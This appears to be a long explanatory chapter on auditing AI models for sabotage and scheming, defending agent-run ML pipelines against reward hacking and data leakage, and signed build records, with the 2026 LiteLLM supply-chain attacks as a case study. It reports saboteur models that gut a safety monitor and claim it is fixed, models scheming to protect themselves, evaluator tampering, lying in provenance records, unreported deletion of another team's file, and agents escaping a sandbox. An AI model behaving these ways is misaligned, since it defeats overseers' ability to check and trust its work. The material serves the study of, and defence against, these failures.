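Some behaviour is too rare in ordinary conversations to show up this way, so developers also create situations that might provoke it. In these audits, one language model plays the user and the tools, and the model being audited responds. Many audits use a tool described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). Anthropic tested its own audit by planting faults for it to find.

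Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had internal knowledge of Anthropic. They trained three copies to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. To do this, they instructed a model to commit sabotage, recorded its responses, and trained the copies on these records with the instructions removed. The copies did not learn to hide the sabotage. They did about as well as the harmless models on standard capability tests, so they would have passed an ordinary release gate.

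The team then ran the audit on the three saboteurs and two harmless models, with the same settings as for a real release. The audit used about 700 starting instructions and produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who examined results in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to examine these, without knowing which models were saboteurs.

He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of suspicious behaviour, then reported that the service was fixed.

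On its own, the automated auditor caught only one of the three sabotaging models. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it left this evidence out of its overall reports on the other two, and their average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models. The researcher found these two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An audit report should therefore include the worst examples as well as the averages.

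Treutlein and colleagues point out that the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the averages harder to interpret. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out automatically. The test was easier because the saboteurs also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, and because the auditor could read their private reasoning and start their answers for them. Such access might not expose a more realistic saboteur. The biggest limitation is that the sabotage was overt. A model that makes its sabotage look like honest mistakes, or behaves well whenever it recognises a test, would be much harder to catch.

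That test was also small, with five models and one experienced auditor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to admit to it. An automated investigator could ask questions and then make ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Because every model had a planted behaviour, these figures don't show how often the investigator would report one in a normal model.

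The investigator reliably found flattery through ordinary conversation, which suggests that an open-ended audit could have caught the GPT-4o problem. Giving it summaries of Petri conversations slightly lowered its overall success rate, to 30.9%, but helped with some behaviours. It identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, the summaries reduced the number of successful attempts from 60 to 37. The choice of scenarios therefore strongly affects what an audit finds.

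### Gram and the wording of a scenario

Google DeepMind developed its own audit for AI agents that write code and do research. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage. In some, a model could protect itself or gain power, and in others it could reach a legitimate goal by doing something the user clearly wouldn't want. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of the simulations.

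Gram builds on Petri, but its standard auditor simulates the situation without pushing the model towards misbehaviour. With an auditor that did push, the rate rose to as much as 8%, according to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post by the DeepMind team. Small changes in wording also affected the results. In one scenario, a Gemini model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%.

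Lindner and colleagues found that the rate usually fell close to zero in more realistic scenarios with fewer nudges, so the 2% to 3% is not an estimate of how often Gemini sabotages real work. They attribute many cases to "overeagerness", in which the models played along with what looked like fiction or pursued a goal too single-mindedly.

This explanation is only partly reassuring. As one of the researchers pointed out in reply to a reader of the post, people can't avoid every phrase that might set off bad behaviour, so a model too sensitive to such phrases is effectively misaligned. For a release decision, it hardly matters whether an agent that disables a safeguard was playing a role.

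The team also gave Gemini models real tasks in DeepMind's own safety code, where a misaligned model could weaken a safeguard. The models did not scheme unless the researchers added prompts encouraging it. When the researchers gave a model a hidden goal, it schemed more often in every test, which shows that the tests can detect at least this kind of misbehaviour.

### When a model recognises the test

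The main objections to all these audits are that they detect only the behaviours they test for, and that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Even a perfect score can be misleading. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit in which a model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models never copied themselves, but only because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

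OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already affected some alignment evaluation results. This awareness is hard to measure, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage when it tested four models (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. But when the researchers asked the models directly, Opus was slightly better at telling the sabotage tests from real use.

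One response is to make the tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues imitated a real coding assistant so well that the models could hardly tell simulated everyday tasks from real ones, though the sabotage scenarios still looked suspicious. Replaying real conversations is more realistic still. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of genuine traffic and nearly 100% of some traditional tests.

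Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. Gemini usually became safer, but it sometimes misbehaved because it concluded that the test was measuring its ability to deceive. In the medical advice experiments, the questions that looked most like tests revealed at least as much drift as the others. Test results are therefore still useful, though a model's awareness of being tested makes them less certain.

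Replaying conversations also partly addresses the complaint that auditors find only what they look for, because they don't have to invent the situations. It doesn't help much with rare behaviour, since a fault that occurs once in ten million answers has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

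The objection is much weaker for a change like the one in GPT-4o. The flattery was common and easy to see, and a few testers sensed that something was wrong before release. Catching it required a test for sycophancy, or a rule that let the testers' doubts delay the launch.

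## AI agents that build models and can alter their own score

AI agents now do part of the work of building models. An agent receives a dataset and a goal, such as the highest possible accuracy on a test set. It edits the training code, runs it, reads the score and tries again. The release gate relies on that score. But the score comes from a program, often a short script in the same folder as the training code, so an agent that can edit the training code can usually edit the script too.

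Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model raises its score without doing the task behind it. Capable models do this without being asked to. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described models from several developers that exploited bugs in its scoring code or interfered with the setup of a task. The models disavowed these strategies when METR asked, so they weren't confused about what users wanted.

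### Changing the scoring script and reading the test answers

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured two ways an agent can inflate its model's score. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes the code that computes or reports the score. Altering a single line can make the script print 99% regardless of how the model performs. In train/test leakage, the model learns from data reserved for the test. It can then repeat the test answers it saw during training, and an unaltered script will report a nearly perfect score.

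Tampering and leakage need different defences. If an agent has tampered with the scoring script, rerunning the evaluation with a clean copy will reveal it by giving a different score. This check doesn't detect leakage, because the model does answer the leaked test questions correctly.

Each run in the experiment began with a fresh folder containing the data, a training script, an evaluation script and a reference version of the scoring code. The agent proposed edits, and the system applied them, trained the model and evaluated it. The system collected three kinds of evidence:

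- A hash of the evaluation script, which is a short fingerprint of the file's contents, showed whether the agent had changed it.
- A log of the files that the training code opened showed whether it had read test data or a file that gave away the answers.
- A comparison of the reported score with the score from the reference code showed whether the two differed.

A difference in scores did not count as cheating by itself, since noise can also cause one. If the system found no changed hash or forbidden read, it labelled the run inconclusive.

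Atinafu and Cohen then compared four settings. In the open setting, the agent could edit the evaluation script and the training code could read everything. The second setting locked the score by computing it with clean code from outside the folder, regardless of any changes the agent had made to its own copy. The third blocked the test data by refusing any attempt by the training code to open them. The fourth combined the two defences.

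The tasks were to predict credit risk, recognise objects in small photographs and judge whether film reviews were positive. Two open language models, TinyLlama and Qwen, acted as agents. The table shows how often an undeserved score got through, which was the same for both models. The scripted attack was a fixed program that always tried both tampering and leakage. The unprompted agents were told to improve the score, with no suggestion that they should cheat.

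| Setting | Scripted attack: tampering succeeded | Scripted attack: leakage succeeded | Unprompted agents: tampering or leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Score locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both defences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each defence stopped the failure it was designed for but did nothing to stop the other. The scripted attack ran 120 times per setting with each model, with 40 repeats on each of three tasks. The repeats mainly confirm that the defences work the same way every time, and don't show how well they would work against an attacker that tries something new.

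Locking the score increased the median run time of the unprompted agents by about 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent made no edits, both defences together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen explain that active agents evaluate their models more often, and each evaluation adds trusted checks. The extra time seems reasonable for a score that the agent can't rewrite, and the relative slowdown would probably be smaller in a pipeline where training takes hours and scoring takes minutes.

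### What the 50% and the zero false alarms mean

The 50% figure needs more caution than the results for the locks. Atinafu and Cohen ran two agent designs, "naive" and "instruction", equally often and report the rate for both combined. That rate would be exactly 50% if one design edited the evaluation script in every run and the other never did.

A rate of exactly 50% would support this explanation, because chance would rarely produce it. Each language model had 240 unprompted runs per setting. If every run had an independent 50% chance of tampering, the probability of exactly 120 cases would be about 5% for one model and about 0.3% for both. Tampering only on certain tasks wouldn't produce 50% either, since three equal tasks would give a third or two-thirds. The paper's summary gives the rate as "≈50%", which may not be exact, so the split between designs is likely but not certain. If it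 is right, the rate depends on which designs were tested, and adding a third that never touched the script would have lowered it to 33%.

The definition of an attempt is also broad, since any edit to the evaluation script counts, even one that adds a comment or fixes a bug. Harmless edits can't explain all the attempts, because reported scores in the unlocked settings were often well above the reference scores. But TinyLlama has only 1.1 billion parameters and the Qwen model 7 billion, and models this small may break a script by mistake.

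The same weakness may explain why the unprompted agents never tried to read the test data. Stronger agents do look for answers. NIST's reviewers manually confirmed cases of what it calls "solution contamination", in which an agent solves an evaluation task with information it wasn't supposed to have.

The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control runs. The two scores differed in 11 of these runs, which the system correctly classed as inconclusive. But the control agent never edited anything, so the result shows only that noise does not trigger the detectors. If an honest agent corrected a mistake in the evaluation script, the system would label the edit as tampering, which is a good reason to have a person make such corrections separately.

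Both defences have further gaps. In the unlocked settings, the reference code was also in the agent's folder, so an agent could have changed both copies and made the scores agree. The file log covers only the training program and can miss files read by another program that the training program starts. Neither defence covers poisoned training examples, and someone would still have to review the training code for a hidden second task.

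Other detectors may catch cases that hashes miss. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on by editing the test files or by writing the expected answers straight into their code, which leaves the test files untouched. An AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, while adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. AI judges were much less consistent at spotting the data leaks in *Malice in Agentland*.

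Locks also leave open any shortcut that nobody anticipated. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives agents a wider range of shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from information stored near the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects eight recurring flaws from past incidents and introduces BenchJack, a tool that directs coding agents to search a benchmark for ways to get a high score without doing the work. A company could run the same kind of test on its release gate before letting an agent build models.

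### Checks that start at different stages

Keeping the test answers and the scoring code where the agent can't reach them is safer. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026) built an environment that does this in *GRACE-DS*, for agents that make predictions from tables of data. The agent sees the training answers and the inputs of the validation set, but never the validation answers or the final test. Its code can't open files, use the network or start other programs. When the agent finishes, the evaluator reruns the submitted model on raw data in a fresh environment and scores it once.

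GRACE-DS also checks how the agent works. It divides the job into stages such as planning, inspecting the data, building features and modelling, and starts each check only once it applies. For example, an agent doesn't lose points for untreated missing values before it has had a chance to build features.

| When the checks start | What they look for |
|---|---|
| At the beginning | use of held-out data, changes to protected data, failed code, excessive run time |
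| After the agent submits a plan | whether the plan covers the score, validation, reproducibility and the risks of the task |
| After it inspects the data | whether it examined missing values, duplicates and other problems present in this dataset |
| After it builds features | whether the submitted model handles missing values and other preparation itself |
| Once it has a model that others can rerun | whether the type of model and its settings suit the task |
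| When it asks for a score | performance on the hidden answers, single variables that predict suspiciously well, comparison with a simple baseline |

The agent receives general hints about unresolved problems but not the exact rules. Given the rules, it could run a command that counts missing values just to pass a check for that command, then ignore the result.

After each step, GRACE-DS calculates a reward from three parts:

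w = 0.55 × performance + 0.15 × plan + 0.30 × code quality.

It then subtracts penalties for ordinary faults, up to a maximum of 60% of w. The cap prevents a few minor faults from cancelling the credit for good work. But if it also applied to serious faults, an agent could earn a higher reward by cheating than by working honestly. For example, an agent that copies the answers into its input data might score 1 for performance, 1 for its plan and 0.8 for its code. Its w would be 0.94, and even the largest penalty would leave it with a reward of 0.376. An honest agent with a weak model might score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, for a lower reward of 0.335.

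GRACE-DS therefore sets the reward for a step to zero after any of four critical errors: using the answer as an input, gaining access to the evaluator's private data, altering the protected copy of the data, or fitting the model on the training and validation sets combined. Combining the sets can be sensible once every choice is final, but doing it earlier means the validation score is no longer an independent check.

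Tsymbalov and colleagues ran eight language models on ten tasks, six times each, for every way of working. In the table, a quality of 0 matches a trivial baseline, 1 matches a strong reference model, and a run that never produced a final score counts as 0. A run is valid if it followed the rules to the end.

| Way of working | Average quality | Valid runs | Runs with a critical error, of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
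| One attempt | 0.536 | 88.8% | 4 |
| Many steps, no stages | 0.527 | 69.2% | 5 |
| Repeated fresh starts | 0.686 | 95.8% | 34 |
| Stages in a fixed order | 0.655 | 84.2% | 0 |
| Stages in an order the agent chooses | 0.754 | 96.9% | 1 |

Repeated fresh starts came second on quality but had by far the most critical errors, all of them forms of leakage. A gate based only on the final score would have ranked this method above stages in a fixed order. It would also have barely separated the agents without stages from the best group, because in completed runs the agents without stages averaged 0.762 on quality and the best group averaged 0.779. The figure in the table for agents without stages is low mostly because of failed runs.

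A fixed order of stages did not work well for every model. One Qwen model completed 38.3% of its runs validly when it had to follow the fixed order, but 86.7% when it could choose the next stage.

Within a task, the process reward was only weakly correlated with the quality of the final result, with an average rank correlation of about 0.3. When Tsymbalov and colleagues told agents to maximise the reward, it rose by at most 0.014 while quality fell by 0.04 to 0.05. The loss was visible in the hidden final test, which is the main argument for keeping that test separate from the feedback an agent receives during the task.

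In a harsher test, the researchers told agents to treat the reward as their only goal and to deliberately avoid solving the task. The 120 runs produced no critical errors, and both reward and quality fell slightly. But the agents made no forbidden attempts either, so the experiment can't show how many serious violations the checks for critical errors would miss. Planting known violations and counting how many the checks flag would measure this better.

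### Variables that do not exist yet at prediction time

A hidden test set can miss a model's reliance on information that won be available in real use. Suppose an agent builds a model to predict, when a patient arrives at a hospital, whether the patient will die there. The historical records include the total length of each stay, which helps the prediction a great deal but isn't known on arrival. The agent hasn't opened a forbidden file, and the scoring script is correct. The hidden test records also include the length of stay, so the model does just as well on them and fails only in real use.

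Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, test agents for this kind of leak. Their audit gives every variable j a label:

Aⱼ = 1 if the value is known by the time of the prediction, and 0 if it isn't.

The audit also requires a record of each variable's origin. If an agent builds a new variable from several old ones, the new one gets the lowest label among its sources. For example, a "risk score" that combines age with length of stay gets a 0 because length of stay has a 0. A constructed variable with no recorded origin fails automatically, so an agent can't hide a leak by leaving the record blank.

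Checking columns by name is much less reliable than checking them by origin. Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns meaningless names, and then misleading ones such as "severity index" for length of stay. A list of forbidden names caught the leak in all ten runs with the original names, but in none after either change. The check based on origin caught it every time. It also made no mistakes on a set of 90 test cases, some with disguised or combined variables. However, the researchers wrote the labels themselves, and independent clinicians haven't yet confirmed them.

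Common scores such as AUC barely show these leaks. On data from 430,731 real hospital admissions, leaking variables raised the AUC by only 0.07, but raised another score, AUPRC, by 0.38. AUPRC summarises how many of the patients flagged by a model really have the outcome. It is more sensitive when the outcome is rare, as in this data, where 2% of patients died. However, choosing AUPRC as the score to maximise doesn't prevent leaks. A simple program that added whichever variable most improved the score chose every leaking variable in all ten runs, whether it was maximising AUC or AUPRC. The program contained no language model, so the leak doesn't require anything like an intention to cheat.

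In September 2026, the language models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each selected a leaking variable in all ten runs when told only to maximise the AUC. When told to predict at admission and use no later information, neither did so in any of ten runs. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leak in all three runs without the instruction about later information. It found that the suspicious variables improved the score but left them out.

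One sentence about timing solved the problem for two current models, which suggests that the problem lay more in the original instructions than in the agents. But ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. In August, an older DeepSeek model leaked in nine runs out of ten despite the same sentence, and GPT-4o leaked in four. Those runs are weaker evidence because their full logs no longer exist. A pipeline that sometimes switches models shouldn't depend on an instruction alone.

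A simple program that removed every flagged variable and retrained the model eliminated the leak in all ten runs, without using a language model. This repair depends on the check being right. When Bao and colleagues made the check miss 20% of leaking variables at random, some leakage remained in six of ten runs. This is close to what chance predicts, because with three leaking variables the probability of missing at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

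### What LeakBench checks, and what it leaves out

The complete audit has six checks, in three classes of severity.

| Check | Severity | What a model needs in order to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Separate patients | fatal | no patient appears in both the training and test sets |
| Prediction time | fatal | every variable is available when the model has to predict |
| Calibration | major | predicted risks are close to the observed death rates |
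| Results by hospital | major | the agent reports performance for each hospital as well as overall |
| Unfamiliar cases | minor | the model doesn't issue unreliable predictions for patients with diagnosis codes missing from its training data |
| Net benefit | minor | acting on the predictions does more good than treating everyone or treating no one |

The audit reports its six results separately, with no total score. Passing four lesser checks therefore can't make up for a fatal leak, much as a critical error in GRACE-DS cancels the points for a good plan. Bao and colleagues also avoid a total because it would give agents a new number to maximise.

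They name six kinds of error that the leakage check does not cover:

- a false record of a variable's origin
- leaks created while the agent's code prepares the data, such as scaling each value by an average that includes test patients
- mistakes in the outcome labels or their timing
- variables that are available in time but have a misleading relationship with the outcome
- unfair or badly calibrated predictions for particular groups of patients
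- most changes in the data after release

False records are the most serious gap for a pipeline run by agents. The check missed the leak when the record falsely named only harmless sources. It is strict about missing information but accepts whatever the agent declares, so an agent does better by lying than by declaring nothing. The remedy is to derive the record from the code that ran rather than from the agent's description. LeakBench can partly do this for agents that write code. Signing the records of a run would make later changes to them detectable.

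GRACE-DS partly covers the second gap because it looks for code that fits a model or a data transformation on held-out rows. It is less useful for detecting timing problems. Its search for single variables that predict suspiciously well might catch an extreme case, but it could miss a variable that helps only moderately. A hospital would have reason to use both kinds of check.

### Cheating rates of current agents

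The agents in *RewardHackingAgents* were small, and much stronger ones were available by late 2026. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often 20 leading models cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

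| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Faisal gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which might easily include the scores of several neighbouring models. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise. Scores also vary widely within one company, with Google's models ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%.

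Besides evaluator tampering, the test counts agents that reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or that cross a boundary they should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that uses different scenarios and found different rates. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%. The next best model reached 39%, and Grok 78%. Neither test predicts the rate in a company's own pipeline, where the opportunities to cheat will be different. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may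 miss some cases.

Even the best rate is too high for a pipeline to rely on. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that the rate should be very close to zero, since agents meet such opportunities many times a day. The average Google pipeline in the 2021 study retrained its models seven times a day, or 49 times a week. If an agent ran each retraining and had a 0.8% chance of cheating each time, the probability of at least one case in a week would be

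1 − 0.992⁴⁹ ≈ 33%.

At 4.1%, it would be 87%. These figures assume that every run gives the agent an opportunity to cheat like those in the test, which is probably too pessimistic for a well-designed pipeline. Locking the score and keeping the test data away from the agent can remove such opportunities.

A low cheating rate also wouldn't rule out the leaks that LeakBench tests for. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model with the best score, chose leaking variables in every run when it wasn't given the prediction time. This broke no rule, so a test for cheating might not detect it.

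The locks work only if the agent stays inside its workspace. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Atinafu and Cohen exclude such escapes from their experiment, and a clean copy of the scoring code offers little protection if the agent can reach the machine that stores it. For capable agents, the final scoring should therefore run on a separate machine, with credentials that the agent never receives.

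## Signed records and combined checks across the stages

Computing a score on a separate machine protects the score but doesn't tie it to a particular file. Someone could still replace the model between the test and the release, or attach a good test report to a different model. An attestation, which is a signed statement of the inputs, code and machine that produced a file, makes both harder.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks such statements before a model, dataset or software package enters training, fine-tuning or live use. The statements follow in-toto, a standard format that developers of ordinary software already use.

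### How a signed record works

Each in-toto statement identifies a file f by its hash H(f) and adds a set of claims c about it. The signer then uses a private key k to compute a signature over both:

σ = Sign(k, H(f) + c).

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, somebody with access to the private key signed these claims about exactly this file. A valid signature doesn't show that the claims are true or that the file is harmless.

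SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Tan and colleagues list as a reference practice, sets requirements for the build process, which turns source code into a finished file. The first build level requires a record of the build. The second requires a hosted build service to sign that record. The third also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the project's own build steps, so that a malicious step can't forge the record.

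Long-lived signing keys have worked poorly. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, used to accept signatures made with developers' personal keys. According to OpenNET's *Каталог PyPI внедрил новую систему проверки подлинности пакетов*, developers had used 1,069 such keys since 2020, of which 29% were missing from the large public key servers and another 35% could not be confirmed in an audit. In 2024 PyPI introduced attestations that use in-toto and Sigstore, a signing service. The build system proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a short-lived key and signs with it, and a public log records the signature. The attestation links the package to a source repository, a build procedure and a specific version of the code. Tan and colleagues' proposal also combines in-toto with Sigstore.

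### Twelve claims about a model

Tan and colleagues point out that SLSA and Sigstore largely omit details specific to machine learning, such as where the training data came from. They therefore define six claims about training and six about release.

| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| data: versions, hashes and sampling rules | identity: name, version, hash and, optionally, the signer |
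| code: scripts, settings and exact version | format: a safe one for weights, with formats such as pickle forbidden |
| software environment: package versions and container image | embedded code: whether the model comes with its own scripts or loaders |
| training settings: optimizer, learning rate, batch size and random seeds | scan results: findings and the versions of the scanners |
| hardware: type of processor and driver versions | evaluation: results of basic and regression tests |
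| the run: start and end times, and hashes of the logs and output files | deployment: the network, file and processor access that the model needs |

The record contains the training settings and hardware details only as hashes, so a supplier can keep them private and still prove later what they were.

The gate checks the file's format and makes sure it can load safely. It verifies any signatures and attestations, then scans packages and model files for hostile code. If the organisation already runs suspicious files in isolation, the gate can use those results too. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records the reasons.

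The gate doesn't automatically block unsigned models, because many outside suppliers don't sign anything. Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads an unsigned model and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, from a public site for fine-tuning. The file is in a format that can run code, so the gate extracts and scans the embedded scripts instead of loading it normally. It then quarantines the model and lists the missing claims, the scan findings and possible remedies, such as converting the file to a safe format or obtaining a signature. If the team opens the model in isolation and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks the model.

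If the supplier resubmitted the same weights in a safe format with a complete, signed record, the gate would probably allow the model, even if the weights contained a backdoor. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The researchers have not yet tested the gate. They plan to try it on a hostile software package, on the malicious files that Zhao and colleagues found with MalHug, and on models with backdoors. Their main measure is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined every unsigned file would score well on this measure against any attack that uses unsigned files. The researchers also plan to measure how many harmless files the gate stops and how often teams ask for exceptions, and these results will be more informative. If most public models arrive without a signed training record, reviewers may soon approve quarantined models out of habit.

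### LiteLLM in March 2026

Two attacks on LiteLLM show what signed records can and can't do. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs call language models from many suppliers. In March 2026 it had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Both attacks stole passwords and access keys from machines that installed the package. Such keys may give an intruder access to a company's training data and model registry.

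The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner, when an attacker stole an access token from its build system in late February. Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, disclosed the theft on 1 March and started replacing its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on to hostile code (Trend Micro, 2026). Any pipeline that requested the scanner by one of those labels then ran the attackers' program.

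LiteLLM's pipeline was one of them. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, notes that the pipeline gave Trivy access to all its secrets, including a long-lived token for publishing on PyPI, and always fetched the scanner's latest release. Tan and colleagues list Trivy among their reference tools for securing a pipeline. A scanner should therefore run without access to the publishing token, and the pipeline should fetch the scanner by hash rather than by a label that someone can move.

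The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *security townhall updates*, the two versions appeared on 24 March from 10:39 UTC and stayed online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

A programming mistake by the attackers exposed them. Version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM contained a file that ran every time Python started. The file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how one user traced the problem to the package after his computer ran out of memory.

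This file would have passed an integrity check. StepSecurity, another security company, found that the package's own list of contents included the file with a correct hash. The attackers had supplied both the file and the list, so the match showed only that the download was intact. A signed build record would have been more useful because the attackers had bypassed the normal build, but LiteLLM only began adding SLSA build records after the attack.

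### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM then made its release process much stricter. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases went through a private repository, the company signed its Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software), and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish.

The second attack went through this stricter process. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) traces it to a master key that somebody had put in a public repository in May. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it (The Vanguard USA, *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, 2026). On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter an experimental LiteLLM system and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, which gave access to every repository.

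The attacker then ran programs in LiteLLM's build system to steal more secrets and obtained the tokens of two engineers. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reports traces of these programs. Earlier in the week of the release, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October, the attacker used one stolen token to start the release of version 1.107.0 and another to approve it.

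| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Date | 24 March | 21 October |
| How they reached users | direct upload with stolen credentials | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Time online | about 40 minutes | about 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI, and up to 2 hours 33 minutes as Docker images |
| Who noticed | a user whose computer ran out of memory | several security companies |

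The security companies spotted the October release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). But it stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half afterwards. The cloud security company Wiz put downloads at about 49,000. At a steady rate, only about 3,000 of those would have come in the first six minutes. Faster removal, or an automatic hold on packages that several scanners have flagged, would have prevented most of the rest.

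### Valid signatures on a malicious release

LiteLLM (2026) confirms that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. LiteLLM's *Verify Docker Image Signature* tells users to check each image against the company's public key. Because the pipeline had signed the malicious images, they should have passed this check. The signature correctly showed that the images came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but it did not show what the attacker had put into them.

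A more detailed check of the build record could have caught this release. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the record listed the code's source as Berri-AI/litellm, while the real repository is BerriAI/litellm. An automated exact comparison of the two names would catch the extra hyphen, which a person could easily overlook. A gate should therefore check a record's contents against expected values as well as verify its signature.

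This would have worked only because of the source the attacker chose. With the owner's token, the attacker could probably have put the malicious code into the real repository, and the record would then have contained the right name.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and announced on 15 November that it had switched to short-lived keys. Short-lived keys are much less useful if stolen, but they would not have stopped the October attack by themselves, because the attacker used the genuine pipeline, which would have received a valid key.

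Comparing the published package with the public source code would have exposed both attacks. The March versions contained code that was missing from the repository. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) describes an analysis by GMO Flatt Security that found three extra files in the October package. A gate can automate this comparison by building the package from source and checking for unexplained differences. It must do this without installing the package, because in October even starting Python to look for the malware triggered it. The comparison misses malicious code that is also in the source.

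Delaying new packages also helps. GMO Flatt Security runs a service that holds back new PyPI packages for three days, and it reports no harm to the service's users in October. Urgent security fixes also arrive three days late, unless someone makes an exception. A delay would offer less protection if everyone adopted it and only users could discover attacks, as in March. It is more encouraging that in October the security companies found the malware by scanning new releases themselves.

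Tan and colleagues recommend restricting outgoing connections by default. This would have stopped the October malware from sending stolen data to litellm[.]dev unless the company's rules permitted that address.

### Verifying the training run itself

A signed training record has the same weakness as a signed package. It shows what the trainer declared, and the trainer may have been mistaken or dishonest. Testing the declaration requires checking whether the declared data and code produced the weights.

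One method is to replay randomly chosen parts of the run, as Liu and Sharma's system does. Repeating 1% of a run takes about 1% of the original computation, but if the trainer saves the model's full state at regular intervals to provide starting points, storage can be expensive. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the weights and the two running averages that the common optimizer Adam keeps for each weight take up

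2 billion × 3 × 4 bytes = 24 gigabytes,

so a thousand saved states need 24 terabytes.

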